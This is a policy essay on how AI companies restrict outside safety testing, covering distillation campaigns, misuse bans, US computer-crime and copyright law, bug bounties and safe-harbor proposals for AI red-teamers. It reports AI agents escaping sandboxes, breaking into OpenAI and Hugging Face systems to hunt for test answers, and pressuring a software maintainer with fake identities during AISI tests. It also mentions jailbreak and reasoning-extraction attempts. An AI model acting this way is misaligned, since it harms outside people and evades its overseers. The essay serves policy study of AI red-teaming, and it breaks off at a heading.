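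On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called this the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique but objected to coordinated extraction, misused accounts and attempts to get around the American developers' controls, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* explains.

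It is less clear how much the copying helped. Anthropic reports that distillation can improve a model significantly with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distill. But the number of exchanges a company copied doesn't show how much better its model became. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied data, and only the Chinese companies have what they need to do this for their own models.

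### When the testers cause the harm

Well-meaning testers can also endanger other people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models internet access and turns off some safety filters to find out what they can do. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 test runs, AI agents had taken unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*.

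In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real software project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, the attempts failed and AISI knows of no harm. AISI was not certain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an internal hacking test that the company ran on its AI agents with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they escaped, shared what they had learned on an improvised message board, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, mostly to look for answers to the test.

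The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had not turned on the monitoring it used for much of its other work. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Neither incident involved an independent researcher with an ordinary account. OpenAI was testing its own models, and AISI was using configurations that were not commercially available (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). Customer rate limits and account bans would not have prevented either one. But if a government institute and a leading AI company couldn't contain their tests, a small university lab with the same access might well do worse. Anyone who tests a capable agent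 without its usual safeguards needs a properly isolated system, live monitoring and someone ready to stop the run.

OpenAI also found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. This is a better safety argument against outside harnesses than any Anthropic gave when it blocked them from subscriptions. But it doesn't justify a general ban, because API customers already use their own harnesses and the companies' classifiers can still screen their requests.

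### How much the cases prove

The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable it found. They come from a period when it banned millions of accounts, so nobody can use them to estimate how common serious misuse is. The companies also have their own interests. 新智元 reports that OpenAI accompanied its November account of distillation with a call for Congress to strengthen export controls.

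Anthropic found none of this misuse on its Fable or Mythos models, except in one distillation case. Stronger safeguards may explain this, but abusers also had much less time to try Fable, which was available for only about two months of the period Anthropic's report covers (December 2025 to August 2026).

A blocked request doesn't prove the company prevented any harm. The platform behind the virus grant application had started using a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and the virus research continued. Even when Claude cooperated, it was not always much help to abusers. In the espionage campaign, it sometimes invented results, including passwords that didn't work.

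### Who pays for a ban

Determined abusers often return after being banned. The people running the virus researchers' platform regained access within days of Anthropic's bans. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. In the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, new accounts appeared within hours, according to Just Security. Some attackers don't need their own account. One criminal spent about three weeks using an API key stolen from a victim, and blocking a stolen key also cuts off the customer who owns it.

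A ban that may delay an abuser by an afternoon ends an honest researcher's project, because the researcher has fewer ways around it. Researchers publish under their own names, and opening an account under a false name would break the contract and could get them into trouble with their university.

Defenders of the restrictions can reply that a safeguard is useful if it makes abuse slower, more expensive or less effective, even if it doesn't stop everyone. There is some evidence for this. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The bird flu researcher also had to settle for worse help.

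The cost of a ban to an abuser depends mainly on how quickly the company imposes it. Suppose a replacement account costs $20 and sends 860 requests a day, the average for Alibaba's accounts at its peak. If the company takes ten days to ban each account, sending 151 million requests requires about 17,600 accounts, which cost $350,000. If it takes one day, the cost is $3.5 million. Alibaba could afford either sum, but a smaller operation might not be able to.

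To get the same tenfold increase from a rate limit, the company would have to cap each account at 86 requests per day. A full Terminal-Bench test would then take two to seven months. Faster detection hinders the abuser just as much without slowing the tester, provided that the detector correctly distinguishes the two.

Restrictions hinder abusers less when they can easily get an equally good model elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abusers may already use different models for different parts of an operation. As open-weight models improve, blocking someone from Claude or ChatGPT will prevent less harm, but researchers who study them will still have no substitute.

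### The restrictions with the best support

The evidence of misuse best supports action against networks of accounts linked by signs such as shared proxies, false identities and stolen payment cards. Distillers, fraudsters and resellers all relied on such networks, but few honest researchers do. Identity checks can also be reasonable when there are specific signs of abuse, because most researchers can pass them. The main exception is researchers in countries the companies don't serve.

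There is also a good case for classifiers that block the most dangerous biology and hacking requests. They forced some users onto weaker models, but they let through three of the five biology cases and block a lot of harmless work. Anthropic itself concludes that classifiers can't reliably separate harmful from beneficial research in these fields and that companies should offer the most sensitive abilities through programs for trusted users.

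The case for tight rate limits as a defence against misuse is weak. The case for banning outside harnesses is also weak, since the espionage group used Anthropic's own harness. The contracts' blanket bans on testing safeguards have little support either. One distiller did try more than 12,000 requests to find ways of extracting Claude's reasoning, then used the successful ones in a larger attack, but a safety researcher might send the same requests and report the successful ones to Anthropic.

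## How the law and companies came to protect security research

Security researchers look for flaws in products, often by attacking them as a criminal would, and then tell the manufacturer. In the United States, this work carried a risk of prosecution and lawsuits that judges, officials and companies have reduced since about 2015. Campaigners who want similar protection for AI testers cite this change as a precedent. But it mostly protects researchers from legal action, and an AI tester is more likely to lose an account than to be sued or prosecuted.

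### When breaking a website's terms could be a crime

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from the 1980s. The act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. It applies to any computer used in interstate commerce, which includes almost every web server, but it does not define "authorization". Prosecutors could therefore argue that a website's terms of service set the limits of authorized access, and that a visitor who broke them was committing a crime.

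A group of academics and a journalism nonprofit challenged this reading in 2016. Two of the academics, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove of Northeastern University, wanted to test whether hiring websites ranked candidates differently by race or gender. They planned to invent job seekers and job postings, mark them as fake and compare the rankings, although the sites' terms prohibited false information. Mislove testified that he worried about exposing his students to prosecution. A senior Justice Department lawyer did not expect such a prosecution but conceded that one was not impossible, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Sandvig v. Barr*.

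The court ruled in March 2020 that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the CFAA. The government had argued that a website could announce a single term on its home page and make it a crime to go further without accepting it. The judge thought terms of service were too long and changeable to give fair warning of a crime, and that the government's reading risked "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". Since the planned research was not criminal, the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the researchers had a constitutional right to do it. Courts elsewhere in the country do not have to follow the decision, as ZwillGen's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020) points out.

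The Supreme Court narrowed the law nationally in June 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money, which his department's policy forbade. Cooley's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) explains that the justices decided, by six votes to three, that this was not a crime under the CFAA. People exceed their authorized access only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as other people's files, and not if they use the parts open to them for a bad reason. Justice Amy Coney Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", as quoted in the Disruptive Competition Project's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*.

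The Court did not settle whether a gate has to be technical, like a password, or can also be a contract term. EFF, a digital rights group, doubts that clever drafting could easily turn a company's terms into a gate. If that is right, most safeguard tests on AI models are not hacking under federal law, because an API customer who sends a jailbreak uses the same key and access as for any other prompt. That would change if the prompt got the tester into another customer's conversations or the company's internal systems.

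### The Justice Department's promise

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases against people doing good-faith security research. Its *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results mainly to make that kind of product or service safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner does not qualify.

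The department also ruled out charging people with exceeding authorized access merely for breaking the terms of a web service open to the public. This includes services with paid registration, if nobody has to approve customers by hand. ChatGPT and the ordinary Claude plans fit that description. Models reserved for approved partners, such as Mythos 5, fit it less well, so their testers may have to rely on the department's more general statements about contracts.

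The Department of Justice says all federal prosecutors must follow the policy and consult its computer-crime section before bringing charges. If the section advises against a charge, prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General before going ahead. But a defendant cannot enforce the policy in court, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. The policy also does not bind the states, which have their own computer-crime laws.

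A researcher also has less protection after a company has clearly told them to stop. The department treats a written cease-and-desist demand as ending the recipient's authorization once they have received and understood it. The court in *Sandvig* left open whether such a demand has that effect. *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2020) calls it "bizarre" that such a letter, which isn't a contract, might count for more than a binding contract.

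An AI company's ban notice could plausibly have the same effect as such a letter. Reid Southen kept testing Midjourney from new accounts after the company banned him. A researcher who did this in the United States today would have a weaker legal position after the first ban than before it. They could still claim good faith, but the department's definition might not cover their work, because it applies to security flaws and near-copies of film stills are a copyright problem. HackerOne (2025), a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws, made a similar argument to the US government. It said that people who test AI systems for toxic content and other harms unrelated to security remain legally exposed because the policy does not explicitly mention them.

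None of these changes stops a company from closing an account or suing for breach of contract. The *Sandvig* opinion explicitly allows for civil liability, and Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the 2022 policy has no effect on private lawsuits under the CFAA. But a contract suit would often be a poor use of a company's money, because the company would have to prove a loss, and a researcher who paid the normal price for every token has caused little. Closing the account costs the company almost nothing and requires no proof.

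### Copyright law and the AI petition of 2024

Security researchers in the United States also had to worry about copyright. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, prohibits bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is a copyrighted work, so a researcher who bypassed the encryption on a car's computer to look for flaws could break the law without copying anything. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office.

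In 2015 the Librarian granted a broad exemption for security research, but limited it to certain products, including consumer devices, cars and some medical implants. The Librarian dropped the list of products in 2018. In 2021 the Librarian also dropped a condition that the research must not break any other law, but warned that the exemption was no defense under other laws. Researchers needed three rounds, over six years, to get an exemption they could use widely. They must still have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the system's owner or operator.

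In the next round, a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. Supporters included HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for security researchers. They widened the request to cover "trustworthiness" research, meaning tests for discrimination, harmful outputs and other faults besides security flaws. Shayne Longpre and Kevin Klyman, who had worked on the safe-harbor proposal for AI research, represented a group of academics at a meeting with the Office in August 2024, according to the Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024).

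The U.S. Copyright Office advised against the exemption that October, although it thought the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives two main reasons. The researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own servers, which an exemption would not change, and the researchers were probably not breaking section 1201.

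To reach its second conclusion, the Office considered three kinds of barrier, starting with accounts. Breaking into a login system would be circumvention, but most district courts have held that using a valid password or key is not, even without permission. A banned researcher who opens a new account with valid details therefore does not violate section 1201, though they may well violate the contract.

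Rate limits did not qualify as locks either, because they only require the user to slow down, not to supply information such as a password. The supporters had described "backoff", in which a program waits longer after each rejected request, as a way of circumventing the limit. The Office observed that backoff looks more like obeying the limit, and that OpenAI itself teaches customers how to do it in its documentation.

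Safety filters and safety training were the hardest case. The Office reasoned that they do not control access to the model, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets through without any special key. The system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt, and any consequences for the user come from how the company interprets its terms. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Office on these exemptions, disagreed about system prompts, the hidden instructions a company gives a model. It thought that tricking a model into revealing them would count as circumvention if the company had trained the model to keep them secret.

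The supporters also argued that fear of section 1201 deterred research, and NTIA agreed. The Office wanted examples of projects that researchers had dropped because of the law, but found none. The best evidence in the record concerned account suspensions and bans. *Masterkey*, a jailbreaking study, had cut back its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated attempts led to suspensions. But it reported no trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and nothing suggested that copyright law had influenced the researchers' choices. Southen had finished his Midjourney project despite the bans.

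The Office set a demanding standard, since people rarely document the studies they decide not to do. But its reasoning about cause was sound. It cited an article by Longpre and his colleagues, which acknowledged that a legal safe harbor would not prevent suspensions. A lawyer for opponents of the exemption had likewise argued at the hearing that the Office had no power to help if fear of breaking a service's terms was stopping projects. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that an official, Suzy Wilson, said the refusal was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

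Some on the losing side were still fairly pleased with the decision. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes the finding that common AI research methods do not violate section 1201. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Cohen, writes in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that the decision reduced researchers' legal risk. A court could still disagree with the Office, but a company that sued a researcher under section 1201 would have to argue that the government's copyright experts were wrong.

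Unlike earlier exemptions, which covered things people had lawfully acquired, the proposed exemption would have covered other companies' servers, where heavy use of an AI model costs the owner money and might make free or cheap services harder to offer. For this reason, the Office said it would have had "significant reservations" even if the supporters had proved their case. The same concern would apply to a future petition. The Office also declined NTIA's request to read the existing security exemption as covering some AI research.

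In the next round, now under way, the Office announced on October 28, 2026, that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the security-research exemption should continue until October 2030. It grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until December 7 to submit evidence, and opponents until February 22, 2027, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. An AI exemption would need better evidence than in 2024, such as an example of a researcher who abandoned a specific test on a lawyer's advice about section 1201.

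### Disclosure policies and bug bounties

While the law was changing, companies began to give researchers permission to look for flaws. A vulnerability disclosure policy explains how to report a flaw and usually includes a promise not to sue people who follow the rules. A bug bounty also pays people for the flaws they report. The US Defense Department ran a well-known early bounty, Hack the Pentagon, in 2016. More than 1,400 people registered to attack a few public websites, and they found 138 valid flaws in under a month, at a total cost of about $150,000.

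That trial showed that outsiders find real problems when they have permission, but it doesn't show how much the legal promise contributed, because participants were also competing for money. Other evidence suggests legal risk matters to researchers. In an online survey that an NTIA working group published in 2016, 60% of security researchers said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. The survey measured only what people said they might do, and researchers who had had trouble with companies may have been more willing to take part.

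Companies' promises differed, so in 2022 HackerOne introduced a standard text, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor. An organization that adopts it authorizes good-faith security research and promises not to take legal action over it. HackerOne advises that an organization should neither decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith nor withdraw the protection afterwards. Both points would matter to AI testers too, because a promise gives them little protection if the company can reclassify a study as abuse after seeing the results.

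HackerOne turns the standard on by default for new customers, so a badge on a customer's page may mean only that the customer kept the original settings. HackerOne names the UK Ministry of Defence, General Motors, John Deere and the US Postal Service among organizations that provide a safe harbor. It also asserts that all top-tier security programs provide one, though it sells such programs itself. Uptake has been slow in industries that started later. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, found that fewer than 10% of the makers of internet-connected consumer devices it checked had a disclosure policy in 2018, and about 27% in 2022.

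The standard text doesn't require a company to keep a researcher's account open, and it doesn't widen the list of things they may test. A company could adopt it, leave its AI model off the list and still close the account of anyone who tries a jailbreak. HackerOne introduced a separate safe harbor for AI research in 2026, which suggests it did not think the original was enough. OpenAI invites "hackers acting in good faith" to report security flaws through its bug bounty, but a researcher who wants to repeat a coding benchmark has no flaw to report.

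### What happened to people who audited social media

Audits of social media resemble AI testing more closely, because in both the researcher depends on a company's servers and often on an account. In 2020 a team at New York University launched the Ad Observatory to study political advertising on Facebook. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanation for showing each one. That October, Facebook demanded that the team stop. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its official research tools.

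Facebook said that it had to protect users' privacy and cited its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Samuel Levine, an official at the agency, replied that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook still did not restore the researchers' accounts. The Supreme Court had decided *Van Buren* two months earlier, but the ruling didn't help the researchers because Facebook hadn't accused them of a crime.

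X, formerly Twitter, went further in July 2023 and sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech there. X alleged that the center had broken its terms by collecting posts automatically and had used another organization's login to a data tool. It wanted compensation for the advertisers it had lost. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed.

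The ruling gives researchers only limited help. Breyer objected to X using a contract claim to recover the cost of bad publicity. He did not decide that researchers may ignore a ban on automated collection, and a company that asked only for the cost of the extra load on its servers might do better. The center also had to defend itself for almost eight months, which a graduate student could hardly manage.

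The European Union goes beyond protecting researchers from punishment by requiring some companies to give them data. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, approved researchers can obtain internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society in the EU. A national regulator approves applicants, who must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe. The companies must also let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data without the full approval process. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data, including through terms that banned automated collection.

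OpenAI must comply with the same rules for ChatGPT by January 2027. Researchers should then be able to request some data on the parts of ChatGPT that the rules cover. They might ask, for example, how often its filters block questions about self-harm. But Article 40 is about access to data, and it does not clearly oblige a company to let researchers send thousands of jailbreaks or to give them a model without its filters.

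### How well the analogy fits AI

Security researchers have classically worked on devices they own. When the researcher known as log4j took apart the software of a Samsung television, Samsung could not stop the experiment, though OpenAI could have taken away the tool the researcher was using. But much security research now involves live websites, and bug bounties have shown that companies can authorize attacks on their own servers. The comparison with AI therefore depends on the kind of security research.

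| | A device the researcher owns | A website with a bug bounty | A closed AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the test runs | On the researcher's copy | On the company's servers | On the company's servers |
| Ways to stop the test | Legal action | Legal action or blocking access | Legal action, blocking access or changing the model |
| Usual repair | A software update | A change to the website | A new filter or more training |
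| Testing the old version again | Possible if the researcher keeps a copy | Usually impossible after the repair | Usually impossible after the company withdraws it |

Having a copy of an open-weight model is the closest AI equivalent to owning the device. The Copyright Office cited the safe-harbor article's observation that independent researchers had mostly tested Meta's downloadable models because nobody could terminate their accounts. Those tests can reveal weaknesses that closed models share, but they can't show whether a closed model's filters work.

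Jailbreaks are also often harder to fix than software flaws. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by correcting a few lines of code, and the researcher can then check the fix and publish. A company can quickly block one jailbreak with a filter, but a reworded version may still get through. A broader filter, like those on Fable 5, will block more harmless requests. Some jailbreaks also work on several companies' models, so a researcher who warns only one company may leave the others exposed.

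This is a reason to delay publishing some details and to warn several companies at once, but not a strong argument against the tests themselves, because criminals can find the same weaknesses. Researchers already limit the harm in other ways. In the jailbreaking studies the Copyright Office examined, they shortened or removed dangerous answers and published only a few examples.

In two respects, AI testers have a better case than the people whose precedents they cite. They usually pay for what they use, unlike someone who copies posts from a website. And a test made up of the researcher's own prompts and the model's replies need not involve anyone else's personal data, so an AI company would find it hard to make Facebook's privacy argument.

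The security precedent covers only part of independent safety researchers' work. The Justice Department took its definition of good-faith research from the Copyright Office, and HackerOne uses nearly the same words. All three refer to finding or fixing "a security flaw or vulnerability". Testing a model's safeguards may qualify under a broad reading of that phrase, but re-running a benchmark or measuring an unreported skill generally does not. Researchers doing this work need a stable model and an account that stays open more than they need immunity from prosecution.

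Companies may also have less reason to offer AI testers a deal. A manufacturer couldn't prevent researchers from examining products they had bought, so it benefited from persuading them to report flaws privately before publishing. An AI company can stop most outside tests by closing the testers' accounts, though it still risks bad publicity. It can't easily stop people from testing through resellers, but researchers who get around a ban that way have little reason to report their results to the company.

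## Safe-harbor proposals for AI researchers

In March 2024, 23 researchers asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith or to close those people's accounts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) drafted wording for both promises in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Red teaming here means attacking a released model to find its flaws. More than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter that month calling for such a safe harbor, according to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

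### What the companies allowed in early 2024

The proposal began with a review of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. None fully protected research into model safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors that mainly covered traditional security flaws, such as a way into other people's accounts. Anthropic and Meta also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its model, as long as testers reported any forbidden output immediately and used it only to document the attack. The reviewers found an appeals process at only three companies, OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

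Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers during work in the public interest. Midjourney had done this most often. They gave details only of Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper whom Midjourney banned, to protect the other researchers' anonymity.

The authors also pooled their own experiences with those of colleagues. Fear of repercussions gave researchers a reason to choose milder attacks, or to test text instead of images. Some were unsure what they could publish, and cautious people might share a finding with only a few contacts. There was also a "strong impression" that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its research program. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said testers also fear that if they upset a company they may not get a job there, a fear that a promise about accounts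 would not remove.

This is evidence that suspensions happened, but not of how often they did. The authors drew on informal conversations and did not count how many people had each experience. They note that their sample leaves out anyone who had avoided safety research altogether. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, so researchers may have feared a ban there more than they needed to.

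The review covered GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and some of the policies have changed since. OpenAI widened its safe harbor in January 2024, after reading a draft of the proposal. The reviewers found no appeals process at Anthropic, which now has one. But the main contracts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still forbid bypassing safeguards, with no exception for research. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, again concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Like the 2024 paper, which it cites, the brief assessed seven developers, so it probably restates the earlier review rather than checking the policies again.

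### The two promises

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone who followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201 of U.S. copyright law, and waive any of its terms that forbade the work. If a third party sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith. The promise would cover only civil claims, because a company can't authorize a crime. In some places it is illegal to generate certain images even to test a filter, and the authors want governments to issue clear guidelines for such testing.

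Under the technical safe harbor, a company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts engaged in good-faith research, and would not limit research because it went against the company's interests. It would also offer a transparent appeals process and reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalized.

The promise to protect researchers from losing their accounts is weaker than the promise not to sue them, because only the first is limited to "reasonable efforts". The difference is understandable, since a company can decide never to sue but can't guarantee that its automated classifiers will never make a mistake. But losing an account is the greater risk for researchers.

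In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, leave other people's data alone and avoid disrupting the service. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Within those rules they could investigate any behavior that the usage policy forbids, such as hate speech, whereas most earlier safe harbors covered only security flaws.

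The authors suggested that universities, government bodies or nonprofits approve researchers, so that companies would not choose their own critics. Each organization would have its own API keys, decide who could use them and answer for any misuse. The authors proposed starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government program through which AI companies already donate credits to researchers. The University of Michigan had set a precedent by acting as an intermediary for research on Meta's user data. A company that would not share control over access could instead commit to a public appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers.

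### How later proposals changed the idea

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who co-wrote the proposal, took it to US policymakers in June 2024. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), they pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but does not yet do the same for AI safety research.

In 2025 Longpre and other colleagues published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which calls for a robust way for outsiders to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. In the California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, Bommasani and colleagues call for a system that passes reports of flaws on to everyone who may need to act, because a flaw in one model can affect the companies that build products on it and sometimes the suppliers of its training data.

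The California report also backs a safe harbor for outside evaluators. This gave the idea more official standing but added little evidence. Its description of how companies discourage research quotes the campaigners, and Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, also co-wrote the 2024 paper. The report does add that thousands of people are willing to test AI models, far more than any company employs or hires for the purpose, which is a reason not to limit protection to a small approved group.

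In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a more conditional safe harbor for professional auditors as well as independent researchers. It would protect them from lawsuits and suspension only if they followed established disclosure practices, did not misuse sensitive information and broke no other laws. Disputes over whether they had met these conditions could be settled afterwards. Companies could offer most of this without waiting for legislation by publishing permission to test and a promise not to retaliate.

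Brundage and colleagues also worried about auditors' liability. A company might sue an auditor whose honest findings lowered its share price, so small audit firms might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. But if the law protected auditors too broadly, it could create a "liability gap", in which neither the developer nor the auditor was liable for harm that the audit should have caught.

HackerOne turned the idea into a standard text that companies can adopt. Companies that adopt it commit to taking no legal action over good-faith AI research, granting "limited exemptions" from restrictive terms of service, and supporting researchers if third parties bring claims (HackerOne, 2026). The text covers testing for safety bypasses and unintended outputs, which HackerOne's earlier text for security research did not clearly include. Unlike the security text, the AI text is off by default, so an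 AI badge on a company's page is better evidence that the company chose to adopt it. HackerOne notes that once a company has switched it on, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off.

Neither the announcement nor HackerOne's guide mentions account suspension. An exemption from the terms of service might remove a company's grounds for banning a tester, but it is not a promise to keep the account open.

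The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The lead drafters of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, those with the most advanced models. Signatories must have independent outside evaluators assess their models. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes two exemptions, one for models "similarly safe" to a model that already complies and one for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator.

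The code's Measure 3.5, on monitoring models after release, comes closer to a safe harbor. Signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, if the evaluators meet certain conditions. Suspending an account would presumably count as technical retaliation. But the measure concerns evaluators the company has selected for access, so it may not help a student with an ordinary API key.

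| Proposal | Lawsuits by the company | Account suspension | Who judges good faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, 2024 | Promises not to sue | Reasonable efforts to avoid it, with appeal and reinstatement | Not the company alone |
| California report, 2025 | Backs protection in principle | Describes bans as part of the problem but drafts no remedy | Not specified |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2026 | Protected if the tester meets conditions | Protected if the tester meets conditions | Can be settled after the test |
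| HackerOne, 2026 | Promises not to sue | Not mentioned | Company and researcher, guided by common practice |
| EU code of practice | No retaliation against selected evaluators | No retaliation against selected evaluators | Not specified, but the code lists conditions |

### What the leading labs have promised

OpenAI made the clearest early move by widening its safe harbor to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. They classed it as a legal safe harbor rather than a promise to keep accounts open. They also emailed OpenAI to ask whether its usage policy had exemptions for research, but got no reply.

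Anthropic's disclosure policy was narrower in January 2026, according to *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026). It required researchers to test "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and to do only what was "minimally required" to prove it existed. Anthropic supported their right to publish but asked to coordinate the timing. Johnson asked Anthropic and OpenAI for comment on HackerOne's new text, but neither responded before publication. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but doesn't name any company that had adopted the AI safe harbor.

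The 2024 review found no safe harbor of any kind for Google's Gemini. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since signed the EU code, so its rule against retaliation is the broadest of these commitments, at least on paper. The companies' published promises to researchers they haven't selected mostly concern lawsuits.

### One student and 6,000 harmful prompts

Suppose a doctoral student at a small university in Ghana wants to know whether a model's safeguards work as well in Twi and Hausa as in English. She writes 500 harmful requests, translates each into the other two languages, and sends every version four times because the model's answers vary. That makes 6,000 prompts from one API account.

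The company will almost certainly notice her activity. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations in a company study. At that rate, her account would collect about 4,700 flags if the monitor works equally well in all three languages. Someone has to distinguish her from a criminal, either before she starts or after her account is flagged.

If the company approves projects in advance, a researcher knows before she starts whether her work is allowed. But the company could favor friendly researchers, and applicants without contacts may never hear back. If selected universities approve researchers instead, hers may not be among them. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies might choose very few partners or leave out their critics. Holding each partner responsible for misuse could reduce the number further, because a cautious university might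 decline to take part.

Under the paper's more detailed plan, researchers register in advance and the company reviews a project only if something goes wrong. A student files a form with her name, API key, university, and the subjects and dates of her research. She can start immediately, as long as the company treats the form as a notice and not an application. If her traffic is flagged, the company's staff compare it with the form. This seems the best of the options, because she doesn't have to wait for permission and the company has a record of what she planned to do before she began testing.

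The plan's criteria also include whether a recognized research institution employs or sponsors the account holder. Southen, the paper's best-known example of a banned researcher, would have failed this test, as would many freelance security researchers. A company could avoid excluding them by accepting a named referee or a record of useful flaw reports instead.

#### Impostors

Criminals could fill in the same safe-harbor form as researchers. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 told it they were doing defensive tests, and the people in Anthropic's biology cases were scientists. A claim of good faith is therefore weak evidence, and even a real research job doesn't prove that the work is safe.

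Longpre and colleagues reply that anyone who broke the rules would lose protection, so misuse would be no more lawful than before. This is a good answer for lawsuits, because an impostor would have to justify their actions in court. It is less convincing for account closures, because someone using a false name has little fear of a lawsuit but benefits if the company waits a week before closing the account.

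The company can reduce an impostor's benefit from a protected account by leaving its filters on. The student wants them on anyway, since she is measuring how often they fail. An impostor would then face the same filters as any other customer but would still get more attempts, which is a real advantage for automated jailbreaks. The form could therefore state how many prompts the project needs, and the company could pause an account that went far beyond that number. A limit of 6,000 prompts would be little use for distillation, which takes far more exchanges.

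#### What counts as good faith

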